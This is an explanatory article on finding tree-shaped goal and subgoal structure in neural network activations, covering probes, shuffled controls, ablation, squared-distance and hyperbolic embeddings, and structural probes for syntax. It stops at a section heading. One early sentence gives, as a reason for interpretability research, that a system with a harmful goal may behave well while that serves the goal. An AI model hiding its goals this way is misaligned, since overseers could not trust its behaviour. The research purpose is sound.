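# Tree-Shaped Geometry of Goals and Plans in Neural Networks

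## What a tree of goals is and how one would look for it in activations

Neural networks turn whatever they process into vectors, long lists of numbers that can be treated as points in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. When a network handles something hierarchical, such as a taxonomy, a proof or a goal with subgoals, the distances and angles between these points may mirror the hierarchy. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning tested this idea on the grammar of sentences in 2019, and other researchers have since applied it to categories, reasoning and plans. For goals, the question is whether, when a network pursues a goal through subgoals, the tree they form is reflected in the distances and angles between its internal vectors.

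The practical reason to look for a goal tree is to learn what an agent intends before it acts, because behaviour is a late and ambiguous guide to intentions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places a language model in a small grid where a locked door blocks the way to the goal and a key opens the door. An observer who sees the agent walk towards the key cannot tell whether the key is a subgoal or the agent's final goal. Another version of the grid has a key but no door, so the same walk serves no purpose. Arghal and colleagues give two more general reasons for looking inside. Repeated failure may reflect a lack of skill rather than the agent's goal, and a system with a harmful goal may behave well for as long as good behaviour serves that goal. A readable subgoal tree would help in both cases.

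### A dinner with seven nodes

Turning on the stove is part of boiling water, and boiling water is part of cooking pasta. Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, use this everyday case to introduce hierarchical behaviour. With a second branch added, it becomes a complete small tree:

- Make a pasta dinner (the goal)
  - Boil the water (a subgoal)
    - Fill the pot (an action)
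    - Turn on the stove (an action)
  - Make the sauce (a subgoal)
    - Chop the tomatoes (an action)
    - Crush the garlic (an action)

A real recipe has more steps, but seven nodes are enough to define the terms. The goal is the root. The tree distance between two nodes is the number of edges on the path between them. A node's depth is its tree distance from the root, so the goal has depth 0, the subgoals depth 1 and the actions depth 2. The seven nodes form 21 pairs, of which six are at distance 1, seven at distance 2, and four each at distances 3 and 4.

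In the tree, "fill the pot" and "turn on the stove" are 2 apart, because the path between them runs through "boil the water". "Turn on the stove" and "chop the tomatoes" are 4 apart, because the path runs up to the goal and back down. But a cook who works down the list does the two actions in each pair one right after the other. If a network tracked only the order of the actions, we would not expect it to place one pair closer together than the other, whereas a network with a subgoal tree might.

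Solway and colleagues argue that organising behaviour as a tree gives a more compact description of what to do and makes solutions to new tasks easier to discover. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* models people as choosing subgoals that reduce the computation needed to plan individual actions. Neither argument is enough to conclude that a given agent has a tree inside it. Early psychologists proposed that each step of a sequence triggers the next, through the sensation of having done it. De Kleijn, Kachergis and Hommel (2014), in *Everyday robotic action*, set out the evidence against such chains in humans, but they also remark that many authors conclude that an action is controlled hierarchically just because it can be described that way. It is easy to make the same mistake with networks, because a network that had memorised four actions in order would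 make the same dinner as one that used a tree of goals.

### Five structures that are easy to confuse

Researchers in this field use "hierarchy" to mean several different things. These differ in what a node is, what an edge means, and whether any part of the network obviously corresponds to a node.

| Structure | What a node is | What an edge means | Where one could read a vector for a node |
|---|---|---|---|
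| Category taxonomy | A concept, such as *animal* or *dog* | One is a kind of the other | At the word for the concept, often averaged over many sentences |
| Sentence tree | A word in one sentence | One depends grammatically on the other | At that word's position |
| Reasoning graph | A premise, an intermediate conclusion or the answer | One helps to establish the other | Over the words that state it |
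| Subgoal tree | A goal, a subgoal or an action | One is part of achieving the other | Just before the network starts on it, or during the work |
| Search tree | A situation that a planner might reach | One possible move leads from one to the other | Often nowhere obvious, since most of the situations never arise |

In the dinner example, turning on the stove is a step toward boiling water rather than a kind of boiling water, so the tree of goals is not a taxonomy. But a network could place the four actions in two groups without representing any plan to cook, just because "pot", "stove" and "water" are related words, as are "tomatoes" and "garlic".

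Grammar can mislead in a similar way. In the instruction "To make dinner, boil the water by filling the pot", the word "filling" depends grammatically on "boil", which matches the goal tree because filling the pot is a step in boiling the water. But "make" also depends on "boil", which puts the goal under its subgoal. Someone who read vectors at these words might recover part of the goal tree even if the vectors encoded only grammar.

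A reasoning graph need not be a tree, since two lines of argument can merge and a later step can reuse an earlier result. Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, build such graphs from worked solutions to problems in logic, arithmetic and programming. To get a vector for a node, they give the model the problem followed by only that node's statement, and average the activations over the statement's words. They compute a node's depth from its longest path to the answer, counting so that the answer is deepest, which is the reverse of depth in a subgoal tree. They define the distance between two statements only when one leads to the other. Under that rule, the dinner example would keep 10 of its 21 distances. The lost distances would include all those between an action for the water and an action for the sauce.

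For planning, the most important distinction is between subgoal trees and search trees. In a subgoal tree, all the children of a goal are necessary, as when making dinner requires both heating water and making sauce. In a search tree, the children are alternatives, such as heating the water in a pot or in a kettle, and the planner chooses one. If researchers can read a network's next five actions from its activation vectors, they have found a single path, but they have not yet shown that the network considered other paths or grouped the five actions under subgoals.

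The subgoal tree is among the hardest of the five to locate in a model's activations. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by asking language models to find paths through small artificial trees, some with exactly seven nodes. Each node is named with a random number, and the model writes these numbers out as it goes, so every node has a place in the text. Goals have no such markers. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) study models that write programs with several parts. They look at four places just before the code for a new part begins: the end of the previous line, the indentation, the variable name and the equals sign. They define a goal as a state that precedes the action, can be achieved by different means, and lasts while the action is under way. They also propose that a language model may repeatedly work out its current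 subgoal from the instructions instead of carrying it forward. If so, the seven vectors of the dinner might never exist at the same time, and the tree would appear only in a collection of vectors that a researcher gathered across the whole task.

### Activations, probes, shuffled controls and ablation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector for every token. The layer computes an update from these vectors, partly by drawing on earlier tokens, and adds it to them, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. In a network that plays a game, the vector may belong to a time step instead of a token. The main model in the study by Sen Sharma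 and colleagues has 64 layers, so a 100-token prompt produces 6,400 activations, each a list of thousands of numbers.

Nobody can see a tree in such lists, so researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen property from the activations while the network itself stays frozen. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the numbers. Dawes and colleagues train one probe to predict each node's depth and another to find a low-dimensional representation of the activations in which the distance between two nodes matches their distance in the tree. They train on half of their examples and test on the other half.

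That split is necessary because a probe can fit patterns that are not in the activations. When seven vectors have thousands of numbers each, some linear map will almost always send them to any seven positions we choose. A probe fitted to one dinner could therefore arrange that dinner's nodes as the correct tree or as any wrong one, so only success on other dinners counts as evidence of a tree.

A shuffled control measures how much of a probe's success comes from this freedom. The researcher scrambles which label goes with which vector, reruns the analysis, and compares the scores. If the probe does almost as well with "fill the pot" placed under the sauce, its original score means little. But the control can't rule out a probe that relies on vocabulary. Suppose that actions always contain verbs like "chop" and "fill" while goals contain words like "dinner". A probe could then tell depth from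 the words alone, and because shuffling destroys that cue too, the real labels would still score much higher. Zhong and colleagues add two comparisons that address this. One shows the model each statement without the problem it belongs to, and the other replaces the activations with simple features of the words.

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the information is present. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) cites work in which probes detected linguistic properties that the network did not need for its task. Researchers use ablation to test whether the network relies on what a probe reads. They delete a direction, or a subspace of several directions, from the activations while the network runs, and check whether its behaviour changes. Deleting almost anything can do damage, so a fair test compares the result with the effect of deleting a random subspace of the same size.

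Ablation can also mislead, as Jiang (2026) explains in *Refit the Probe* with an example of two coordinates. Suppose the network writes the same fact in both coordinates, and the probe reads the first. Deleting the first coordinate makes that probe fail, but a new probe can read the fact from the second. If the rest of the network was using the first coordinate, behaviour collapses even though the fact is still available. If it was using the second, behaviour doesn't change, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the fact was irrelevant. Jiang recommends training a new probe after every deletion and continuing until no linear probe beats chance. This is slower, and it still misses anything the network stores in a nonlinear form. A lack of effect is also hard to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the network may have another route to the same behaviour.

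### Three claims of rising strength

"The network represents the tree" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that the tree can be decoded, meaning that a probe predicts depths or distances correctly on held-out examples and beats its controls. This may require very little computation by the network. If the recipe is in the prompt, the network's activations contain much of the recipe's text, and a sufficiently powerful probe can compute the tree from that.

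A stronger claim is that the distances between vectors reflect the tree, so that nodes close together in the tree have vectors close together. Being able to decode the tree from activations does not guarantee this. If seven nodes have vectors of equal length, each at right angles to all the others, then all 21 distances are identical and carry no information about the tree, but a linear probe can still read off every node's depth. A distance probe tests a claim between these two. It searches for a projection of the activations in which distances match the tree, so a positive result supports a claim only about that projection, which may cover a small part of the space the network works in.

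The strongest claim is that the network uses the tree. A general loss of competence after an ablation is weak evidence for this, because a tree predicts which abilities should suffer. Interfering with "boil the water" should disrupt filling the pot and lighting the stove, but not making the sauce. Researchers can also swap activations between two runs. Making tea also begins with boiling water, so if they replaced whatever encodes "make a pasta dinner" with its counterpart from a tea-making run, the cook should still fill the pot but no longer prepare the tomatoes. Even this result wouldn't show that the tree is encoded geometrically, since a network could use a tree that it stores as something like a list of names, without the distances between activations reflecting the tree's structure.

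Searches for such trees often look for three geometric patterns. The distances between vectors may follow distances in the tree, so that "fill the pot" is nearer to "turn on the stove" than to "chop the tomatoes". The vectors may have low four-point hyperbolicity, written δ, which means that the distances among any four of them are close to distances on some tree. Or they may show hierarchical orthogonality, where the step from a parent's vector to its child's is at right angles to the parent's vector. Of these, only δ can be measured without labels for the nodes, which matters when the aim is to find a plan that nobody knew in advance. How closely distances can match those in a tree depends on the space in which the vectors lie.

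## How a tree can be laid out in flat and in curved space

To measure the distance between two vectors, researchers usually subtract them coordinate by coordinate, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Mathematicians call a space with this distance flat, or Euclidean. Much of the literature considers flat space poorly suited to trees. *Hyperbolic Large Language Models*, a survey by Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2025), lists limited capacity for large taxonomies as one of flat space's two main drawbacks. Whether this matters for a neural network depends on how closely the distances have to match the tree and how many dimensions are available.

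### A centre and three leaves

A goal with three subgoals can't be laid out exactly in flat space, however many dimensions the space has. In the tree, each subgoal is 1 away from the goal, and any two subgoals are 2 apart. In flat space, two points that are each 1 from a centre are 2 apart only if they lie directly opposite each other. The second and third subgoals would both have to lie opposite the first, which puts them at the same point when they should be 2 apart. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) give this argument in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* and conclude that the only trees that fit flat space exactly are chains.

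According to Linial's *Finite Metric Spaces*, the best compromise places the leaves in a plane at angles of 120°. If the edges have length 1, the leaves are then √3, or about 1.73, apart. Mathematicians measure a layout's error by its distortion, which is the largest ratio of layout distance to tree distance divided by the smallest. A perfect layout has distortion 1, and enlarging a layout doesn't change its distortion. Here the ratio is 1 for the edges and √3/2 for the pairs of leaves, so the distortion is 2/√3, or about 1.155.

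Adding more leaves increases the distortion only slightly. If every leaf has its own axis, all leaves are 1 from the centre and √2 apart, so a centre with a million leaves has a distortion of at most √2, about 1.41. The dinner tree from the previous section can also be laid out with fairly low distortion, about 1.20, in only three dimensions. In this layout, the goal is at the origin and the two subgoals are 1.20 away from it, on opposite sides along one axis. The two water actions are 1.87 along that axis, one unit to either side in a second direction. The two sauce actions are 1.87 the other way, one unit to either side in a third direction.

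### One perpendicular direction for every edge

The problem disappears if the *squared* distances, rather than the distances themselves, have to match the tree. Put the centre at the origin and the three leaves at (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Each leaf is then at squared distance 1 from the centre, and any two leaves are at squared distance 1 + 1 = 2, which are also their distances in the tree.

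Coenen and colleagues prove that the same method works for every tree. The root goes at the origin. Each edge gets its own vector of length 1, at right angles to the vectors of all other edges, and each node goes at its parent's position plus the vector of the edge between them. Two nodes that are *m* edges apart in the tree are then separated by *m* perpendicular steps of length 1, and by Pythagoras' theorem their squared distance is *m*. We can call this a squared-distance embedding. For the dinner tree it looks like this:

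| Node | Water edge | Sauce edge | Pot edge | Stove edge | Tomato edge | Garlic edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a pasta dinner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Boil the water | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make the sauce | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fill the pot | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn on the stove | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chop the tomatoes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Crush the garlic | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

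"Turn on the stove" and "fill the pot" differ in two columns, so their squared distance is 2. "Turn on the stove" and "chop the tomatoes" differ in four, so their squared distance is 4.

An exact layout needs one dimension per edge, so the dinner tree, which has six edges, needs six dimensions. No exact layout can use fewer, because all exact layouts of a given tree have the same shape and differ only in position and orientation. A complete binary tree of depth 10 has 2,047 nodes and so 2,046 edges. It would fit in a network whose activations have 4,096 numbers, but not in the larger version of the language model BERT, whose activations have 1,024.

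An approximate layout needs far fewer dimensions. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so Coenen and colleagues also consider a layout that adds a random step of length about 1 for each edge. In *d* dimensions, the squared distance between two nodes *m* edges apart then averages *m*, with a standard deviation of *m*√(2/*d*). (The paper prints a different formula for the deviation, but this one follows from its derivation.) With 4,096 dimensions, the typical error is 2.2 percent. The worst error should be about 12 percent among the two million pairs of nodes in the tree of depth 10, and not much above 17 percent in a tree of depth 20, which has two million edges. This layout is also easy to build, since placing a node requires only its parent's position and a new random direction.

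Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances in BERT matched sentence trees, and asked why squared distance should work better than distance itself. Coenen and colleagues answer that 2 is the smallest power that works for every tree. If distance raised to a power *p* equals tree distance, then each leaf of a star is at distance 1 from the center, and any two leaves are 2^(1/*p*) apart, which is more than √2 when *p* is below 2. As the number of leaves grows, the distance between the closest two can't stay above √2 by any fixed margin, so for any such *p*, a large enough star can't be laid out this way.

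The squared-distance pattern requires a separate direction for each step in the tree. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a possible explanation of the BERT result, that the difference between two words' vectors encodes the grammatical relation between them. A network that did the same for goals might use one vector for "first part of" and another for "second part of". The stove is the second part of the first part of dinner, and the tomatoes are the first part of the second part. Adding the two vectors in either order gives the same sum, so both actions would be at the same point, although they are 4 steps apart in the tree. A network could therefore encode every relation in a plan and still not show the pattern.

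Someone who measures ordinary distances in a squared-distance embedding will find the square root of the tree distance. Long paths then look too short, and the distortion equals the square root of the longest path: 2 for the dinner tree, and about 4.5 for the binary tree of depth 10. But the order of the distances is still correct, so each node's neighbours in the tree are still its nearest points. De Sa, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings*, saw a similar split when they laid out a family tree of 344 mosses and their ancestors. Their best flat layouts got distances wrong by 75 percent on average, yet achieved a perfect score for ranking each node's neighbours first. (They call that average error "distortion" too, so 0 is perfect in some of their tables.)

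### Adding up coordinate differences

The table of ones and zeros also works for another distance, the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. This is how far someone walks between two points in a city with a rectangular street grid. Each difference in the table is 0 or 1, and squaring doesn't change either number, so the stove and the tomatoes are again 4 apart.

Every tree fits this distance exactly, usually with fewer coordinates than it has edges. To construct such a layout, *Trees and Markov convexity* (Lee, Naor and Peres, 2007) divides the tree into paths that run only downwards and gives each path one coordinate, which records how far one travels along that path from the root to a node. In the dinner tree, one path can run from the goal through the water to the pot, and another from the goal through the sauce to the tomatoes. The edges to the stove and the garlic each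 form a separate path. With the coordinates in that order, the stove is at (1,0,1,0) and the tomatoes are at (0,2,0,0), and the differences add up to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The binary tree of depth 10 needs 1,024 coordinates instead of 2,046. If small errors are acceptable, the number can be far lower. *Dimension reduction for finite trees in ℓ_1* (Lee, de Mesmay and Moharrami, 2011) proves that it needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of nodes.

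Unlike ordinary and squared distances, this distance depends on the choice of axes. The point (1,1) is 2 away from the origin, but after a rotation by 45° it is 1.41 away. A researcher could therefore miss a perfect sum-of-differences tree by looking along the wrong axes.

### How fast the distortion grows

With ordinary distance in flat space, distortion grows with the size of the tree, but extremely slowly. Jean Bourgain proved in 1986 that the distortion of complete binary trees with *n* nodes grows at least as fast as √(log log *n*), however many dimensions are available. In 1999 Jiří Matoušek proved that no tree with *n* nodes needs more than that, up to a constant factor. Since the logarithm of *n* is roughly proportional to the depth of a complete binary tree, we can also write the rate as √(log depth). For this quantity to double, a tree of depth 10 would have to grow to depth 10,000.

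*Yet another short proof of Bourgain's distorsion estimate* (Kloeckner, 2013) shows where the distortion comes from. Suppose a layout never shrinks a distance and never stretches one by more than a factor *D*. Take a node, one of its children, and that child's two children. If both grandchildren were almost 2*D* from the top node, the paths to them would both be almost straight, with the child near the middle of each. The grandchildren would then nearly coincide, although they must be at least 2 apart. At least one of them must therefore be a little closer to the top node, which reduces the stretch by an amount of order 1/*D*. If we keep one such grandchild under each child and skip every other level, we get a binary tree of half the depth with a slightly smaller stretch. We can repeat this about log₂(depth) times. The stretch cannot fall below 1, so *D*² must be at least of the order of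 log(depth).

Kloeckner also shows that, to leading order, the distortion is at least √(log₂ depth) divided by 2√2. This lower bound guarantees a distortion of 2 only when the depth reaches about four billion. The true distortion may well be higher, but the theorem gives no reason to expect large distortion in trees the size of plans. *Euclidean Embeddings of Acyclic Hypergraph Line Metrics* (2026) extends the √(log log *n*) rate to a wider family of tree-like structures, in which the nodes are overlapping groups and two groups are neighbours if they share enough members.

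The log *n* growth rate sometimes quoted for trees comes from a different theorem of Bourgain's, which covers any *n* points with any consistent set of distances. Linial explains that networks called expanders reach this rate. An expander can't be split into two large parts without cutting many edges. A tree is close to the opposite, since cutting any one edge splits it.

Flat space does much worse when the number of dimensions is small and fixed. If a star with *n* leaves is laid out in a plane, again with no distance shrunk and none stretched by more than a factor of *D*, the leaves are at least 2 apart. Discs of radius 1 around them therefore don't overlap, and all the discs lie within *D* + 1 of the centre. Comparing areas shows that *n* is at most (*D* + 1)², so the distortion must grow at least as fast as √*n*. Babilon, Matoušek and colleagues (2002) prove in *Low-Distortion Embeddings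 of Trees* that distortion of order √*n* is also enough for any tree with *n* nodes. The same comparison of areas shows that a binary tree of depth 20 has a distortion of at least 51 in the plane. In a thousand dimensions, the argument gives no useful limit because there is so much room.

| What one lays out | Where | Distortion in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| A tree with *n* nodes | Flat space, any number of dimensions | Grows like √(log log *n*) |
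| Any *n* points with given distances | Flat space, any number of dimensions | Grows like log *n* |
| A tree with *n* nodes | Flat plane | Grows like √*n* |
| Any finite tree | Hyperbolic plane | As close to 1 as one likes |

### Room that grows exponentially

The last row of the table explains the interest in hyperbolic space, which has constant negative curvature. In a flat plane, a circle of radius *r* has circumference 2π*r*. In the hyperbolic plane with curvature −1, the circumference is 2π sinh(*r*), which grows exponentially. At radius 5 it is about 466 instead of 31, and at radius 10 about 69,000 instead of 63. The number of nodes in a binary tree also grows exponentially with depth, so the room in the hyperbolic plane grows about as fast as the tree does.

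One common way to draw this plane, the Poincaré disc, puts all of it inside a circle of radius 1. If *x* and *y* are two points in the disc and |*x*| is the ordinary distance of *x* from the centre, their hyperbolic distance is

d(*x*, *y*) = arcosh( 1 + 2|*x* − *y*|² / ((1 − |*x*|²)(1 − |*y*|²)) ).

Here arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. Near the rim, the two factors in the denominator approach zero, so a small step on the page covers a long hyperbolic distance. The same formula in more dimensions gives distances in the Poincaré ball.

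We again place the three leaves at angles of 120° around the centre. In a perfect tree, the distance between two leaves would be exactly twice their distance from the centre. In flat space, the distance between them is always 0.866 of that ideal. In the hyperbolic plane, it is 0.894 of the ideal for leaves at radius 1 and 0.971 for leaves at radius 5, which reduces the distortion to 1.12 and 1.03. De Sa and colleagues explain that as two points move outwards, the shortest path between them bends towards the centre and becomes almost as long as the route through it. In a tree, the path between two siblings also runs through their parent. The distance between the leaves falls short of the ideal by at most 0.288, however far out they are, so the error is negligible when the edges are long.

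The size of a tree's layout affects how well it fits in hyperbolic space, but not in flat space. *Weighted Embeddings for Low-Dimensional Graph Representation* (2024) notes that hyperbolic space resembles flat space near the origin and that its curvature becomes noticeable only further out. A tree with very short edges therefore gains almost nothing from the curvature.

### Sarkar's construction and its cost

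Sarkar (2011), in *Low Distortion Delaunay Embedding of Trees in Hyperbolic Plane*, used this property to fit any finite tree into two dimensions. De Sa and colleagues describe a version for the Poincaré disc:

1. Choose a length τ for all edges, place the root at the centre, and space its children evenly on a circle at hyperbolic distance τ.
2. Pick a node whose children still need places. Reflect the disc so that this node moves to the centre. The reflection preserves all hyperbolic distances.
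3. Divide the circle around the node into equal angles. The node's parent already occupies one direction, and each child gets one of the others, at distance τ.
4. Reflect everything back, and repeat until every node has a place.

Every edge now has length exactly τ. Distances between nodes that aren't neighbours come out slightly too short, because the shortest path cuts each corner. The loss at each corner has a limit that depends only on the angle, so it matters less when edges are longer. For a distortion of at most 1 + ε, De Sa and colleagues set τ to ((1 + ε)/ε) · 2 log(2*k*/π), where *k* is the largest number of edges at any node. This choice is cautious, since for the dinner tree and a distortion of 1.1 it gives edges of length 14, while edges of length 2 already achieve 1.08.

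Hyperbolic layouts require high numerical precision. A point at hyperbolic distance *r* from the centre lies only about 2*e*^(−*r*) from the rim of the disc, and a computer that rounds this gap to zero can no longer distinguish the point from the rim. De Sa and colleagues calculate that a distance of *d* takes roughly *d* bits to store, whereas flat space needs only about log *d*. The number of bits therefore grows in proportion to the longest path in the tree. WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, needed almost 500 bits per number in two dimensions, but 32 bits were enough in ten dimensions.

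Ordinary computer arithmetic can represent points in hyperbolic space only up to a limited distance from the centre. *The Numerical Stability of Hyperbolic Representation Learning* (2022) derives a maximum radius of about 38 for 64-bit numbers in the Poincaré ball. *sHGCN* (2025) gives a limit of about 10 for 16-bit numbers, and the software library *hyperbolix* (2026) limits the radius to 12.6 for 32-bit numbers. In a binary tree of depth 10 with edges of length 5, the leaves lie about 47 from the centre, too far for 64-bit numbers. In *Low-distortion and GPU-compatible Tree Embeddings in Hyperbolic Space*, Van Spengler and Mettes (2025) measured how precision affects distortion for the moss tree, whose longest path has 30 edges. Using an improved version of Sarkar's construction in ten dimensions, they got a distortion of 9.42 with 64-bit numbers and 1.06 with 417 bits of precision, which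 they reached by combining several 64-bit numbers.

Sarkar's construction also needs the tree as input, and training a network to find a good hyperbolic layout is harder. In *Why Are Hyperbolic Neural Networks Effective?*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of hyperbolic network on two hierarchies and checked, for example, whether nodes ended up further from the root than their parents. All three did significantly worse than layouts built directly with De Sa and colleagues' method, even when both used 32-bit numbers.

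### Testing four points at a time

So far we have started with a tree and looked for points to match it. Four-point hyperbolicity (δ) starts from the points instead. Take any four points *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, divide them into two pairs in each of the three possible ways, and add the two distances within the pairs:

- d(*a*, *b*) + d(*c*, *d*)
- d(*a*, *c*) + d(*b*, *d*)
- d(*a*, *d*) + d(*b*, *c*)

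For these four points, δ is half the difference between the largest and second-largest sums. For a whole set, δ is the largest value for any four of its points, though researchers with many points usually check only a random sample.

For the four actions in the dinner tree, pairing the pot with the stove and the tomatoes with the garlic gives a sum of 2 + 2 = 4, and the other two pairings each give 4 + 4 = 8. The two largest sums are equal, so δ is 0. This holds in every tree, because the two pairings with the largest sums both cross the path that separates one pair of nodes from the other. Conversely, if δ is 0 for every set of four points, the distances fit some tree exactly, though that tree may have edges of different lengths and extra nodes.

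For the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the two pairings along the sides each give 2, and the pairing along the diagonals gives 2√2, or about 2.83. δ is half the difference, or about 0.414. A square ten times as large has a δ ten times as large, which makes raw values hard to compare between networks. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines relative hyperbolicity, δ_rel, as δ divided by the largest distance in the set. For the square, δ_rel is 0.414/1.414, or about 0.293. Some papers double this figure and would report 0.586. Without the doubling, the triangle inequality keeps δ_rel at or below 0.5, so a higher value must come from another convention or from a mistake.

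When we apply the test to the squared-distance embedding of the dinner tree, using ordinary distances, δ is about 0.073 and δ_rel about 0.037. These values are small but not zero, even though squaring the distances recovers the tree exactly. By contrast, δ is exactly 0 for any set of points that are all equally far apart, like the seven perpendicular vectors in the previous section. The tree that fits those points is a star around a centre that isn't in the set, not the tree of goals.

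Whether a network represents a tree is therefore a separate question from whether its space is hyperbolic. Curvature helps most when there are few dimensions. *Weighted Embeddings for Low-Dimensional Graph Representation* reports that the experiments that made hyperbolic embeddings popular showed their advantage particularly with 10 or 20 dimensions. A language model has thousands, enough to give each edge of a large plan its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others. Even if the model's activations do not look hyperbolic, it may have stored the whole tree in flat space, where a probe for squared distances could find it.

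## Probes that recover sentence trees from word vectors

Researchers first found the squared-distance pattern in the vectors that language models compute for sentences. In the sentence tree, or dependency tree, of "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is 1 edge from "was", while "store" is 4 edges from "was" even though the two words are adjacent. John Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses this sentence to explain why a network that predicts text might benefit from something like a tree. A network that used only neighbouring words would base its prediction on "the store was out of food" and get the continuation wrong.

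### From word vectors to a parse tree

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested two early language models, ELMo and BERT. Neither had seen a parse tree in training. The method, called the structural probe, works as follows:

1. Run a sentence through the frozen model and take one vector *h* for each word from a chosen layer.
2. For two words *i* and *j*, multiply the difference of their vectors by a matrix *B* and square the length of the result. This number, ‖*B*(*h_i* − *h_j*)‖², is the predicted tree distance.
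3. Adjust *B* until the predictions are as close as possible to the true distances, over all pairs of words in all training sentences.
4. For a new sentence, compute every predicted distance and build the minimum spanning tree. To do this, go through the pairs from closest to farthest and draw an edge unless earlier edges already connect the two words.

The chef sentence has 11 words, so it contributes 55 distances to the third step, and the fourth step would keep 10 pairs as edges. The same *B* has to work for every sentence. For the larger version of BERT, *B* can contain about a million numbers. Hewitt and Manning fitted these numbers to sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences with annotated trees, and scored the probe on other sentences from the same collection.

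Distances do not show which end of an edge is the parent. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a second probe, in which the squared length of *Bh* for a word matches that word's depth in the tree. The word with the smallest value should be the root. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) combines the two probes to get a tree with directed edges.

| Source of the vectors | True edges recovered | Roots identified |
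|---|---|---|
| None: each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors before it adds context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| The same, averaged with more weight on nearby words | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| The same, passed through an untrained network layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The fairest comparison for ELMo is with the untrained layer, which is the same size. ELMo leads it by 17 percentage points, much less than its lead over the context-free vectors. Even at the best score, 82.5 percent, about three of the 19 edges in a 20-word sentence would be wrong on average. If errors were independent, fewer than 3 percent of such sentences would have a perfect tree.

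Hewitt and Manning also limited the number of dimensions in *B*'s output and found no gain beyond 64 or 128. We would expect sentences to need about that many, because 64 dimensions can hold an exact squared-distance embedding of any 65-word sentence. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a follow-up study of a multilingual BERT in which a single linear probe could reconstruct tree distances in every language tested.

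In an exact squared-distance embedding, every tree edge has a squared length of 1. Coenen and colleagues applied the probe to BERT-large and found that the average squared edge length ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation. They suggest that BERT may record quantitative information about these relations that is missing from dependency grammar. But the probe may fit some relations worse than others, and we can't tell from the averages which explanation is right.

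Coenen and colleagues also found grammatical information in BERT's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each other token. Given the weights for two words, a linear classifier predicted whether a grammatical relation linked them with 85.8 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It identified which of 30 types of relation linked them with 71.9 percent accuracy. So even if the distances between vectors reflect the tree, the network may get its grammatical information from somewhere else.

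### Curved and non-linear probes

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, tested whether a curved space fits BERT's trees better than a flat one. Their probe multiplies each word vector by a matrix, maps the result into a 64-dimensional Poincaré ball, and compares hyperbolic distances with tree distances. On ELMo and BERT, it recovered 2.6 to 4.2 percentage points more of the tree edges than the flat probe, with larger gains on long sentences. It did slightly worse than the flat probe on the context-free vectors, so its gains on ELMo and BERT were not simply due to being better at parsing.

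This looks like evidence that BERT's grammar is hyperbolic, but a comparison in the appendix of the paper weakens it. Chen and colleagues gave the flat probe a second matrix and put a simple non-linear function, such as a sigmoid, between the two:

| Probe | BERT-base, layer 7 | ELMo before context | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, two matrices, linear | 79.9% | 26.7% | 18.7% |
| Flat, two matrices with a sigmoid | 84.5% | 29.8% | 22.0% |
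| Hyperbolic | 83.7% | 25.8% | 19.9% |

A non-linear flat probe can match the hyperbolic one on BERT, so the main gain does not require curvature. The hyperbolic probe keeps some advantage, because the flat probe does better than it on vectors that contain no grammar, which suggests that the flat probe does more of the parsing itself.

The depth scores give another reason for caution. In Chen and colleagues' formulas, a vector of length *r* ends up at hyperbolic distance 2*r* from the centre of the ball. Their depth probe uses only distances from the centre, so it can represent exactly the same depths as a flat probe with every matrix entry doubled. Yet on BERT-base their probe identified 91.3 percent of roots, compared with 88.0 percent for the flat probe. Curvature can't explain this difference, so it must come from something else, such as the training procedure or the number of dimensions.

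The hyperbolic probe also squares its distances, although trees fit hyperbolic space without squaring. Words 9 edges apart should therefore be only 3 apart in the ball, a very different layout from Sarkar's construction. Curvature made the biggest difference when Chen and colleagues limited the probes to two dimensions. The flat probe then recovered 24.3 percent of edges and the hyperbolic one 40.5 percent. We would expect this from the geometry of trees, but we can infer little from it about a network with hundreds of dimensions.

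*A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (White, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) keeps the structural probe's aim of matching tree distances but replaces its linear comparison of vectors with a non-linear similarity function, known as a kernel. Such probes can find trees that a linear probe distorts, but their success does not show that the distances in some linear projection of the activations match the tree.

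### Angles for the type and direction of a relation

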